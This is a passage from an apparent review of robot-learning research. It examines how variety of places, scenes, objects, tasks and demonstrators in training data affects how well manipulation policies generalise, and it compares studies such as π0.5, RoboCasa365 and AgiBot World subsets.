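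The team trained one policy for each combination of places and demonstrations, and every larger set of places contained the smaller ones. The curve therefore reflects only one order of adding places. Starting with a different kitchen or office could have changed the left end of the curve, and repeating the experiment with several random orders would show by how much.

It is also unclear how the result applies to a robot that performs many tasks, because each of these policies performs only one. A robot with fifty tasks might need 32 places for each, or it might learn to handle unfamiliar lighting and clutter in one task and apply that skill to the others. Lin and colleagues did not study this because they expected it to require data from thousands of tasks.

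The policies also started with considerable visual experience, because they used a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and adjusted all of its weights during robot training. This approach scored 0.90 on the pouring task, compared with 0.66 for the smallest pretrained version and 0.03 for an encoder of the same size trained from scratch. The thirty-two places that were enough for these policies would have been far too few without the pretraining.

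The collection device also limited the choice of places and tasks. It worked out its position from the camera image, a method that could fail in dark rooms or in front of blank walls. Collectors therefore looked for places with plenty of visual detail, and Lin and colleagues suggest adding objects or textures where there are too few. The team avoided tasks such as opening drawers because a large object can fill the camera's view and make the device appear stationary. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about how many kitchens the training data must cover before a robot can open an unfamiliar drawer.

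### From three homes to 104

Black and colleagues studied longer household tasks with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They trained each version for 40,000 steps so that all versions would see the same number of unique samples. Any improvement therefore had to come from the variety of the data rather than its volume. If the samples were spread evenly, each location in the 104-location set supplied about one thirty-fifth as many as each location in the 3-location set.

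The test rooms were mock kitchens and bedrooms where no training data had been collected. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. As in the study by Lin and colleagues, it earned points for partial progress. In the drawer task, for instance, it got one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. Each policy normally had ten trials per task, and the testers alternated between policies so that changes in the room would affect them all.

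Average performance generally improved as the number of locations increased. In a separate test, the robot had to pick out a named object from five on a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or sink. Success also rose with the number of locations, and it rose faster for familiar kinds of object, such as cups and scissors, than for kinds absent from the training data, such as funnels and pill bottles. Black and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the new household items that come with each new home. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more locations from the effect of more varied items.

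The team trained a control model with data from the test rooms to judge how much of the generalisation gap remained. The model trained on 104 other locations performed about as well as the control, so for these tasks and rooms, being in an unfamiliar place reduced the robot's performance very little.

This result leaves open whether training in more than 104 homes would improve performance further, because the control is a reference level that a model can exceed. Suppose that both models earn 80% of the points. They might lose the other 20% on slippery plates or heavy blankets that would be difficult in any home, including one the robot had trained in. With more homes, the robot would train on more plates and blankets, which could raise its performance above the control's. Black and colleagues stopped at 104 homes, and to show that performance had saturated they would need to add many more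 and find no further improvement.

The match itself is also somewhat uncertain, because with about 40 trials per model, a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. The four tasks compared were all in the training data, so the comparison can't show that 104 homes would be enough for ironing or cooking.

The labels on the graph can also mislead, because "3 locations" refers only to the mobile robots. Every model had first been pretrained on action data from other robots, some of it from laboratories and some from arms that the company had fixed to surfaces in a wide variety of homes. These arms were lighter and easier to transport than the mobile robots, so the company could take them to more homes. The 3-location model had therefore already learned from many kitchens and bedrooms, though with a different robot.

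Black and colleagues tested how much this earlier training mattered. A model trained only on mobile-robot data from the 104 locations did significantly worse than the version with pretraining. Even a model trained only on data from the test rooms did significantly worse. A company that records in three homes and trains a robot without such pretraining should therefore expect much worse results than the 3-location model's. The slope of the curve is also specific to models with this pretraining. It shows how much additional homes help a model that has already seen many others, and they might help more or less if it hasn't.

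Black et al. and Lin et al. used very different robots and policies, but both found that more places help even when the amount of data stays the same. Their numbers shouldn't be combined into a general rule, because 32 places gave success rates of about 90% on short tabletop tasks, while performance on tasks such as bed-making was generally still improving beyond 32.

### A check with phones

In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study by Lin and colleagues with a different robot arm and a hand-held gripper built around a smartphone. They recorded 1,600 demonstrations of the mouse task in 32 indoor and outdoor environments, with 25 demonstrations for each of two mouse-and-pad combinations per environment. Performance in unfamiliar conditions again rose with the number of environment-object pairs. They report two power-law correlations, with magnitudes of 0.96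 and 0.88.

This makes it less likely that the original trend depended on one device or one set of rooms. The check is limited, though, because it used the same task and only three test scenes, and one researcher, Chuan Wen, worked on both studies. The team mainly wanted to confirm that the phone recorded useful data. Their 64 pairs are far fewer than the 1,191 in the earlier forecast, so the forecast remains untested.

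Fang and colleagues also studied where people should record corrections to an existing policy. Their phone app shows the movement the policy would make, so a user can spot a mistake and demonstrate a better one without a robot present. They started with a block-sorting policy trained on 25 demonstrations in each of four rooms, then added 48 corrections, either all from one room or 12 from each of the four.

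| Corrections added | Score in the fourth room | Average score in the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 48, all from the fourth room | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 48, with 12 from each room | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Spreading the corrections raised the score in the other three rooms by 6 points but lowered it by 5 points in the fourth. More surprisingly, corrections from the fourth room alone raised the score in the others by 21 points. The policy probably lacked mostly knowledge of the task itself, such as which block to pick up next, and people could teach that in any room. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't measure zero-shot transfer, because the original policy had already trained in all four rooms.

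### When prediction error and success disagree

Punamiya and colleagues ran a more systematic study in 2026 using EgoVerse, the collection of video from head-mounted cameras. The study covered two tasks, folding T-shirts and placing cups on saucers, and used the part of the collection in which they had varied people and scenes separately.

One experiment used 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 training scenes, with between 3.75 and 60 minutes of video from each, and tested the policy on scenes that other laboratories had recorded. Adding scenes generally reduced the error for every amount of video per scene. The benefit was greatest with little video per scene for T-shirts, but greater with more video per scene for cups. The result for cups suggests that the policy needed a certain number of examples of the movement before it could benefit from new surroundings.

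The total amount of video grew with the number of scenes in that experiment. In a cleaner experiment, Punamiya and colleagues kept the total at four hours and increased the number of scenes from four to eight. Error in new scenes fell for both tasks. This agrees with the robot studies, although it covers only one doubling.

The number of people had a less consistent effect. With the total held at four hours, policies trained on eight people folding T-shirts had lower errors than policies trained on four, but in the cup task, four people gave slightly better results than eight. Punamiya and colleagues suggest that differences between people's movements may do more harm than good in a task with less room for variation.

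No robot performed either task in these experiments. Punamiya and colleagues measured offline prediction error, which compares the movements that a policy predicts with those that a person made in the same recorded situation:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert \hat a_t - a_t\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat a_t$ is the predicted movement at time step $t$, $a_t$ is the recorded movement, $T$ is the number of time steps and $D$ is the number of values that describe a movement. A computer can calculate this in minutes for any number of policies, which makes large controlled comparisons practical.

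However, Lin and colleagues found that this error often does not match success on a real robot. When they increased the number of training objects for the pouring task to 16, the offline error rose even though the robot's score improved. In another comparison, adjusting only a small set of added weights in the image encoder gave an error of 0.0049 and a robot score of 0.72, while adjusting the whole encoder gave a higher error of 0.0060 but a better score of 0.90. They decided to use offline error mainly to catch policies with obvious faults.

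One reason for the mismatch is that the formula gives every moment equal weight, so an error of two centimetres counts the same while the hand crosses an empty table as when it closes around a cup. The formula also penalises a policy for approaching the cup from the left if the person approached from the right, even if both would work. Finally, it only tests situations from the person's recording, but a robot that makes a small mistake ends up in a slightly different situation, where it may make a larger mistake.

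The EgoVerse results still have some value. Punamiya and colleagues asked about scenes, and the closest match in the study by Lin and colleagues is the number of training environments. As that number grew, offline error improved along with the robot's score, falling by 17–18% with each doubling in both tasks. In the experiment with environment-object pairs for pouring, offline error ranked all six policies in the same order as the robot trials did. The two measures disagreed mainly when Lin and colleagues changed only the objects or compared different ways of training the encoder.

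The finding that more scenes help is fairly credible, because offline error has agreed with robot trials on similar questions. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since the doublings that cut offline error by 17–18% removed 28–44% of the gap in the robot's score. The finding that extra people slightly hurt performance on the cup task is weaker still, because people differ in how they turn and pass a cup, and a policy that learns from eight of them may predict a good movement that the person in the test recording didn't use. Punamiya and colleagues say they need more robot trials to find out whether either kind of diversity improves a robot's performance.

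## Simulation and factor-by-factor studies: which kinds of variety matter

Experiments that add real places change many things at once, so researchers can't tell which differences helped, and the largest used about a hundred places. In a simulator, a researcher can raise a kitchen counter by five centimetres and leave everything else alone, or build thousands of kitchens. Simulation is less realistic, though. A simulated drawer sticks only if somebody programmed it to, and *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) lists many ways simulated data can differ from real data, including the tasks, objects, starting positions and cameras.

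### Copying a demonstration into a new kitchen

A simulated kitchen is of little use for imitation learning until someone demonstrates a task in it. Several teams use a program called MimicGen to make new demonstrations out of old ones. As *MESA* (2026) explains, the program cuts a human demonstration into segments, each tied to one object, and works out the gripper's path relative to that object:

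$$T_{\text{rel}}(t) = T_o(t)^{-1}\,T_e(t), \qquad \tilde T_e(t) = \tilde T_o(t)\,T_{\text{rel}}(t)$$

Here $T_o$ is the position and orientation of the object, $T_e$ is that of the gripper, and the tilde marks the new scene. If the mug in the new kitchen stands 20 cm further left and faces the other way, the gripper's path moves and turns with it.

This multiplies positions and surroundings, but it doesn't add new ways of holding a mug. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 human demonstrations of each task into 10,000. All 10,000 were generated from the same 100, so they vary much more in what the camera records than in how the robot grasps.

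### From 5 kitchens to 2,500

Nasiriany and colleagues built 2,500 kitchen scenes by combining each of 50 layouts (floor plans) with each of 50 styles (sets of appliances, fittings and surface textures). They copied the layouts from homes for sale in five parts of the United States and designed the styles themselves.

To measure the value of more scenes, they trained the VLA GR00T N1.5 on generated demonstrations of 17 short tasks, such as opening a drawer. They then tested it in ten other simulated kitchens, first zero-shot and then after further training on 50 demonstrations per task from those kitchens. The effective numbers in the table are Vendi scores, calculated by treating two kitchens as half alike if they share a layout or a style and as completely different if they share neither.

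| Training scenes | Layouts × styles | Effective number | Zero-shot success | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 1 | 3.4 | 29.6% | 53.3% |
| 25 | 5 × 5 | 8.7 | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| 2,500 | 50 × 50 | 99 | 44.7% | 62.4% |

The first step multiplied the number of scenes by five and raised zero-shot success by 10 points, or 4.3 points per doubling. The second multiplied it by a hundred but added only 5.1 points, or 0.8 per doubling. The second gain is uncertain, because each score comes from about 500 trials and chance could shift the difference by up to six points either way. However, the gain was similar after further training, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

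The 2,500 scenes combine 50 layouts with 50 styles, so they are closer to 100 distinct elements than to 2,500 distinct places. Once a policy has seen every layout and every style, another scene adds only a new combination. The combinations still have some value because, with every style appearing in every layout, the policy can't learn that white cupboards mean a sink on the left. The effective number of 99 depends on the similarity rule, but any rule that treats kitchens as partly similar when they share a layout or a style will give a figure far below 2,500.

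Returns still diminish when kitchens are counted by their ingredients. Going from an effective 3.4 kitchens to 8.7 added about 7 points per doubling, and going from 8.7 to 99 added about 1.5 per doubling. The first step may have been unusually valuable because it introduced variety in fittings. With only one style, every training kitchen had the same appliances and textures, and four more styles were enough to show the policy that these can change.

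The curve may also have flattened because unfamiliar kitchens were no longer the main cause of failure. In other experiments with the same model, Nasiriany and colleagues measured 43.0% success on short tasks in the training kitchens and 41.9% in the ten test kitchens. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but it suggests that most of the remaining failures would have happened in a familiar kitchen too. Better demonstrations would probably reduce those failures more than another thousand scenes would.

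Earlier work in simulation needed many more generated environments. In CoinRun, a 2018 platform game with program-generated levels, agents trained by trial and error on 16,000 levels still did better on those levels than on new ones. ProcTHOR, a 2022 generator of furnished houses, produced 10,000 houses for training simulated robots to find objects, and robots trained in more houses did better in unfamiliar ones. The CoinRun agents learned to see from scratch, which may partly explain why they needed so many levels.

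### More tasks, and more of the same

Nasiriany and colleagues also varied the number of tasks. They pretrained the model on human demonstrations of 50 or 300 tasks, then gave it 50 demonstrations of each of 16 longer tasks that were absent from pretraining and measured its success on them. The success rate was 11.2% without pretraining, 23.8% with 50 pretraining tasks and 32.3% with 300.

The 300 tasks also came with six times as many demonstrations, so the extra data could have caused some of the improvement. But when Nasiriany and colleagues added 1,615 hours of generated demonstrations of 60 tasks the model had already trained on, success on the 16 new tasks fell back to 22.7%, cancelling the benefit of the wider range of tasks. The generated data added four times as many hours as the expansion to 300 tasks had. They attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the generated data.

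The only check on a real robot took place in one kitchen. A model trained on 140 real demonstrations of four tasks succeeded 61.8% of the time, and one that also trained on simulated data succeeded 79.8% of the time. Simulated experience can help a real robot, at least when the team redraws the simulated images to match the real cameras. The check did not vary the number of simulated kitchens, so it can't confirm the shape of the curve.

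### More scenes or more objects

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of variety directly, entirely in simulation. A π0.5 policy practised picking up household objects in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated homes, and learned from its own attempts. It started with a success rate of about 30% and went through ten rounds of practice, with 20 attempts per task in each.

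The team trained one set of policies on a single kind of object, a box, in 1, 4, 8 or 16 scenes, and another set on 1, 4 or 8 kinds of object with one scene each. They tested both sets on boxes in eight new scenes and on eight new kinds of object, including a knife, a bowl and a wine bottle.

The researchers tried several ways of learning from practice. The simplest trains the policy on its own successful attempts. Another leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic, a second network that predicts how well an action will turn out. The policy proposes 32 actions, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest. More box scenes raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 31 points with the first method and 36.5 with the second. On unfamiliar objects, both methods did worse than the policy did before any practice.

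More scenes also meant more practice, since the robot made 200 attempts in each scene. The comparison at eight tasks is fairer because the group of policies that practised in eight scenes and the group that practised on eight objects both made 1,600 attempts. The scene group did 6.6 points better on unfamiliar scenes, and the object group did 9.4 points better on unfamiliar objects.

Practising on more objects helped in unfamiliar scenes more than practising in more scenes helped with unfamiliar objects. With a third method, which uses the critic to retrain the policy, practising on more objects eventually beat the original policy on both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar scenes. Practising on boxes in as many as 16 scenes barely helped with unfamiliar objects. Korniak and colleagues point out that a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object usually changes how it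 has to grasp. A robot that has only lifted boxes, even in many different rooms, has had little practice at picking up a knife.

The kind of object mattered as well as the number. With the critic choosing among actions, success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew to include soap dispensers and salt shakers, which have a similar shape. The same step added other objects and more scenes, so shape may not explain all of the gain. The team also tested LIBERO, a set of tasks that require quite different movements from one another. Practising on up to 64 of these tasks did not improve performance on the rest.

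The study concerns practice by a policy that already had broad training, and a policy learning from demonstrations might respond differently. Eight scenes and eight objects took the same amount of practice but prepared the robot for different things, so a single measure of breadth is likely to be misleading.

### Which changes robots find hardest

A factor of variation is a feature of a situation that can be changed on its own, such as the lighting or table height. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed five factors one at a time while a real robot picked up six kinds of object. The robot's policy had trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations.

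| What changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 52.8% |
| Camera direction | 45.8% |

Each changed condition had only 24 or 36 trials, so the order of the first few rows is uncertain. The drop for table texture and camera direction, however, is too large to be chance. The ranking reflects the training data as well as the difficulty of each factor. The camera pointed in the same direction throughout the training data, while backgrounds varied widely. A dataset with one background and fifty camera directions might well have reversed their order.

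In simulation, Xie and colleagues tested seven factors, adding object texture and table position. They kept the number of demonstrations per task fixed and spread them over 5, 20, 50 or 100 training environments. The largest drop in success from changing a single factor shrank from about 40 percentage points with 5 environments to less than 10 with 100. This is some of the clearest evidence that variety helps even without more demonstrations, although the test environments differed from the training environments only in factors that had been varied during training.

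Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, considered a team that has a few demonstrations of its own task and wants to supplement them with a large shared dataset. They generated shared datasets in simulation that matched the team's setup in every respect except one. Then they increased the variety of one factor in the shared data and measured success on the team's task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

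| Factor that didn't match | Own data only | Shared data added | More camera positions | More object textures | More table textures | More object arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 17 | 43 | 90 | 43 | 43 | 30 |
| Object texture | 30 | 93 | 97 | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Table texture | 43 | 67 | 80 | 63 | 83 | 70 |
| Object arrangement | 10 | 27 | 47 | 33 | 27 | 57 |

Varying the camera position in the shared data more than doubled success when the cameras didn't match, and varying the arrangement of objects did the same when the arrangements didn't match. Object texture hardly mattered. Varying the camera also helped when the mismatch was in the table texture or the arrangement. This may be because moving the camera shifts every object in the image, so the policy learns not to rely on where things usually appear.

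All these policies had some demonstrations of the test task, so the results aren't zero-shot. Saxena and colleagues report that real-robot experiments on seven tasks supported the same conclusions.

Camera position was important in both studies, and Nasiriany and colleagues found the same in their simulated kitchens. On 16 of their longer tasks, moving the cameras slightly reduced success from 40.6% to 28.8%, and starting with the arm slightly out of place reduced it to 27.9%. Rewording the instruction lowered it by only about 2 percentage points. The results differ more for table texture, which caused one of the largest drops for Xie and colleagues but a moderate one for Saxena and colleagues.

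A high rank doesn't always mean that a team should collect more data on that factor, because some factors can be held constant instead. Xie and colleagues found that the loss in success roughly doubled as they widened the range of camera and table positions, and they suggest keeping both as constant as possible. For a household robot, that is realistic only for the camera, because the company that builds the robot can fix the camera's position but can't choose the height of its customers' counters.

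### Learning the parts and recombining them

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested recombination on a real robot that put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied fork type, fork position, container type, table height and table texture, with four versions of each. That makes 1,024 combinations, but 16 are enough to include every version at least once.

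They recorded ten demonstrations for each of 16 combinations, changing one factor at a time from a standard setup. They then tested the policy on 90 setups that differed from the standard in two factors, which none of the recorded setups did.

| Training data | Successes out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations plus BridgeData V2, an earlier robot dataset | 59 |
| Varied demonstrations only | 28 |
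| Unvaried demonstrations plus BridgeData V2 | 22 |

The policy needed both the 160 varied demonstrations from one kitchen and the large earlier dataset from elsewhere.

Some pairs of factors combined much better than others. The robot succeeded in 32 of 36 setups that paired a new type of fork with another factor, probably because forks are so similar. It succeeded in only 2 of 9 setups that paired a new fork position with a new table height. Both affect where the gripper has to go, so the robot needed a grasp unlike any in its training data. Gao and colleagues conclude that physical factors are harder to combine with each other than with visual ones. Their main results support this only weakly. Among pairs that didn't include fork type, the robot succeeded in 15 of 27 setups that paired table texture with a physical factor, and in 12 of 27 that paired two physical factors.

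Xie and colleagues also tested pairs of factors in simulation. For 16 of the 21 pairs, changing both factors was about as hard as changing the harder one alone, within 6% either way. This is encouraging, but most of their factors were visual, and a policy that ignores both the wallpaper and the lighting can handle changes to both without combining what it learned about each.

The order in which collectors change the factors can also matter. In the "stair" strategy of Gao and colleagues, the collector changes the fork, keeps the new fork and raises the table, then keeps both and swaps the container. This covers the same versions of each factor as returning to the standard setup after each change, but in more varied combinations. The team compared the strategies in two kitchens where no training data had been collected.

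| How the team varied the demonstrations | Successes in two new kitchens, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Stair | 31 |
| One factor at a time, returning to the standard setup | 24 |
| No variation | 1 |

All three policies in this table also trained on BridgeData V2. Without it, the stair policy failed in all 40 trials, and the policy trained on one change at a time succeeded in 11. The new kitchens had different lighting and clutter, which the team had not deliberately varied, so training on a few factors carried over to others. However, two kitchens are a small sample, and much of the robustness to those other factors may have come from BridgeData V2.

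### Using factors to decide what to collect next

No single ranking of factors can be right for every policy, because policies have different gaps in their training. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the value of each factor for the policy and task at hand. The factors are table texture, lighting, camera position, surrounding objects, background, table height, object position and the robot's starting position.

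Suppose a team has recorded some demonstrations that vary the lighting, some that vary the table height, and so on. It takes out all the lighting demonstrations, trains a policy on what is left and tests it in new conditions. Then it puts the lighting demonstrations back in stages, training and testing at each stage, and fits a curve:

$$\hat S(n) = 1 - a\,(n+m)^{b}, \qquad a>0,\; b<0$$

where $\hat S$ is the predicted success rate, $n$ is the number of lighting demonstrations and $m$ is the number of all the others. About four points are often enough. The team repeats this for the other factors and spends its remaining budget where the curve is still rising fastest. To save effort, Zha and colleagues usually put factors together in pairs, which takes 12 trained policies for five factors.

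They compared the method with three alternatives on five simulated tasks. The first divides the new demonstrations equally among the factors, the second assigns them all to the factor with the lowest success rate, and the third, Re-Mix, is an existing method for weighting data.

| Method | Average success with 20 extra demonstrations | With 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Factored scaling curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |
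| Equal split | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Lowest success rate first | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Re-Mix | 45.0% | 47.2% |

The method's advantage over an equal split at 100 demonstrations ranged from almost nothing on one task to 27 points on another. On the first task, the factors mattered about equally, and dividing the budget among them all in proportion to their curves worked better than concentrating on one. On real robots, the method raised success by up to 26 points over the alternatives, but the size of that gain is very uncertain because each policy had only about 15 trials.

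The best factors to vary when collecting demonstrations depended on the task. They were table texture and lighting for putting a mouse in a drawer, and camera position and surrounding objects for one version of folding a towel. Background had so little effect in the real-world experiments that the team stopped varying it. Extra demonstrations with new object or robot positions also added little, apparently because the first batch already covered those positions well.

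Training and testing a dozen policies takes a lot of work, so Zha and colleagues tried a substitute that needs no robot trials for the curves. They photograph the starting scene in the places where the robot will work, find the most similar starting image in the training data for each photograph, and average the similarities. This resembles the coverage measure that compares a dataset with a reference collection, but similarity is computed with the trained policy's own image encoder. On three simulated tasks with 100 extra demonstrations, the substitute led to an average success rate of 67%, compared with 69% for the full method and 64% for an equal split. It is therefore one of the few diversity metrics with evidence that acting on it improves a policy.

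### Listing factors or visiting buildings

Lin and colleagues varied whole environments instead. They object that a list of factors leaves out any the researcher didn't think of, and how the factors interact.

The first half of the objection is strong, particularly against simulation. None of the lists above includes a stiff drawer, a wet plate or a reflection in an oven door. Xie and colleagues reduced the largest loss in success to less than 10 points, but they tested on the same seven factors they had varied in training. A simulator can't reveal an eighth factor unless someone programs it in. The 31 successes out of 40 in new kitchens are the best evidence against the objection, because those kitchens were real and differed in ways nobody had chosen.

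Interactions seem to be a smaller problem, at least for factors that only affect appearance. Interactions between physical factors can be serious, as the 2 successes out of 9 with a new fork position and a new table height show, but researchers can measure them once they know which factors to combine. Zha and colleagues test their real policies with several factors changed at once, so their curves include the effects of some interactions between the factors on their list.

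The reply to Lin and colleagues is that a team can't tell from a count of buildings what to collect next. Suppose a robot trained in 100 homes fails in three of the next ten. Going by the count, the team would visit more homes. With a factor test, they might find that the robot fails whenever the counter is above a certain height, and they could then record the missing heights in one afternoon with an adjustable table. In the simulated experiments of Zha and colleagues, the choice of factors made a difference of more than 11 points on average, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 100.

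The two approaches work best in sequence. New buildings expose problems that nobody had listed, and factor tests then show which data would fix them most cheaply. How a team should divide its budget between the two is still open. Zha and colleagues compared their method with other ways of choosing factors, and Lin and colleagues compared different numbers of places. Neither team took a policy trained on a hundred targeted demonstrations and one trained on data from a few more homes, collected at the same cost, and tested both somewhere new.

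## Re-sampling and auditing existing datasets

Researchers can study variety without collecting new data. They take an existing dataset, draw subsets of equal size that differ in one kind of variety, train a policy on each and compare the results, although the computing can be expensive. The DROID experiment with 20 scenes worked this way.

However, the subsets rarely differ in only one respect. Khazatsky and colleagues let DROID's collectors choose tasks to suit each scene, so a subset with fewer scenes also has a different mix of tasks, and probably fewer objects and camera positions. Any of these could have contributed to the difference in results.

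### Three ways to take a tenth of AgiBot World

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three subsets from AgiBot World, each with 10% of the data. The first covered a random tenth of the settings, which limited the variety of scenes. The second covered the tenth of the tasks most relevant to their tests, which limited the variety of skills but kept most of the scenes. The third contained a random tenth of the recordings of each task, which kept both kinds of variety.

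They pretrained a policy called GO-1 on each subset, then trained all three versions on the same demonstrations of four test tasks. Testers who did not know which version was running scored each step of a task 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the average scores.

| Pretraining data | Making a sandwich | Wiping a table | Folding shorts | Pouring water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the settings | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
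| A tenth of the tasks | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| A tenth of every task's recordings | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Pretraining on the whole dataset gave an average of 0.58, so switching from a tenth of the settings to a tenth of everything helped about as much as the further tenfold increase in data. The third subset scored highest of the subsets even though only 59.2% of its recordings contained the skills the tests required, compared with 71.1% for the hand-picked tasks. But almost all of its advantage came from the sandwich and pouring tasks.

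To compare scenes with skills, Shi and colleagues tested each policy in familiar conditions, with visual distractions, and with new objects and surroundings. They repeated the study with a second policy, RDT, which gave these scores:

| Pretraining data for RDT | Familiar | Visual distractions | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the settings | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| A tenth of the tasks | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
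| A tenth of every task's recordings | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

In familiar conditions, limiting the scenes reduced performance about as much as limiting the skills. With new objects and surroundings, limiting the scenes reduced performance by 0.13, compared with 0.06 for limiting the skills. GO-1 showed the same pattern, with drops of 0.13 and 0.08. Shi and colleagues conclude that scene variety matters more than skill variety when conditions change.

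I would expect some of this difference to come from how they drew the subsets.

The subset with fewer settings kept only ten or eleven of about a hundred, and a different random draw might have done better or worse. Tasks in AgiBot World also belong to particular settings, so removing most of the restaurant and shop areas probably removed many of the tasks recorded there. The other subset benefited from hand-picked tasks, although this gave it no lead in familiar conditions. Cutting 90% of settings doesn't remove the same amount of variety as cutting 90% of tasks, so the ranking could change with different cuts. The evidence that scene variety helps under changed conditions is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than skills.

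### One kind of robot or many

AgiBot World contains only one robot design, so Shi and colleagues couldn't vary the number of designs by sampling subsets of it. Instead, they compared two versions of RDT, one pretrained on AgiBot World and the other on Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many robots. They then trained both further on robots that AgiBot World lacks.

With 125 demonstrations per task on a simulated single arm, the two versions scored 0.21 and 0.22. With 1,000, the AgiBot World version scored 0.58 and the Open X-Embodiment version 0.50, even though Open X-Embodiment includes data from that type of arm. On a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot World version again scored higher, 0.43 to 0.38, but it was worse at folding shorts.

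This is good evidence that a policy can adapt to a new robot without pretraining on many kinds of robot. It doesn't show, and Shi and colleagues don't claim, that variety of robots is useless. The two datasets differ in much besides their robots, as noted in the earlier comparison, and AGIBOT staff took part in the study. Open X-Embodiment is also less varied than its list of robots suggests, because four types of robot account for more than 85% of its real data, according to *OXE-AugE* (2025).

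*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026), a more controlled study, suggests that extra robots help only if the policy can relate them to each other. The researchers kept the amount of data fixed and changed what it contained. In simulation, more varied camera positions and appearances steadily improved transfer to a target robot, but more varied grippers and arms barely did, raising success from 42% to 44%. In the tests of new robot bodies, success was on average 23 points higher with paired data, which included two robots doing the same task along similar paths, than with unpaired data.

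### When differences between people confuse the policy

Two people may move a gripper along the same 30 cm path, one in one second and the other in two. Many policies predict a short run of movements at a time. A policy that predicts one second of movement should predict 30 cm for the first recording and 15 cm for the second, although the camera image is the same. Shi and colleagues argue that this variation in speed makes learning harder without teaching the robot anything useful. They want to keep variation in the path, which can reflect a choice of strategy.

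Their correction trains a second network to predict the usual speed from the camera images. For each training example, it then chooses how much of the recording to use:

$$L = \arg\min_{l}\,\big|\,\hat v(o_t) - v(a_{t:t+l})\,\big|$$

Here $\hat v(o_t)$ is the predicted amount of movement and $v(a_{t:t+l})$ is the amount in the next $l$ steps of the recording. In the example, the network would predict the average, 22.5 cm. The program would take 0.75 seconds from the fast recording and 1.5 seconds from the slow one, then stretch or compress each to one second, so that the robot learns the same movement from both.

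Applying this in both pretraining and later training raised GO-1's average score from 0.46 to 0.53 with a tenth of the data, and from 0.58 to 0.64 with all of it. The method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

The experiment shows that uneven speed is harmful, but not that a team should use fewer demonstrators. One person's speed also varies, and Shi and colleagues did not compare data from few people with data from many. Punamiya and colleagues made that comparison, using two hours of human video from a single scene. Adding people reduced the error in predicting a new person's movements, both for folding clothes and for placing cups. Data from more people may therefore help a policy cope with different styles, even if some of their habits are worth removing.

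Detours are one such habit. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which used AGIBOT's data-collection system, reports that policies kept about 90% of the extra distance in demonstrations with unnecessary detours. But some movements that look wasteful are useful. When the robot had to look around before choosing which arm to use, demonstrations that included the search raised correct choices from 50% (chance) to 100%. A filter that removed long paths could therefore delete behaviour the robot needs.

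### Two labs, two tables, two tasks

Variety can also mislead a policy when two features always change together. Suppose two labs each contribute 100 demonstrations to a shared dataset. The first lab always records "put the cup in the bowl" on a white table, and the second always records "put the sponge in the bowl" on a wooden one. Both objects are on both tables. The dataset has two scenes and two tasks, but a policy can get every training example right by looking at the table and ignoring the instruction. A policy that does this will pick up the cup when someone asks for the sponge at the white table.

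If each lab instead records half of its demonstrations on the other lab's task, there are still two scenes, two tasks and 200 demonstrations, but knowing which table a demonstration uses no longer helps predict its task. Exchanging files between the labs would change nothing, because each recording would keep its original table and task. The results below show what happens when each lab records a smaller share of its demonstrations on the other lab's task.

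| Share of each lab's demonstrations on the other task | Information the table gives about the task | Best possible accuracy without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

*APT* (2026) explains why training doesn't correct the problem by itself. Ignoring the instruction can increase the training loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. In the original dataset this uncertainty is zero, so the policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its loss. With a 10% exchange, the limit rises to 0.47 bits.

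Ordinary tests can miss this fault. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the image was usually enough to identify the task.

### Islands in Open X-Embodiment

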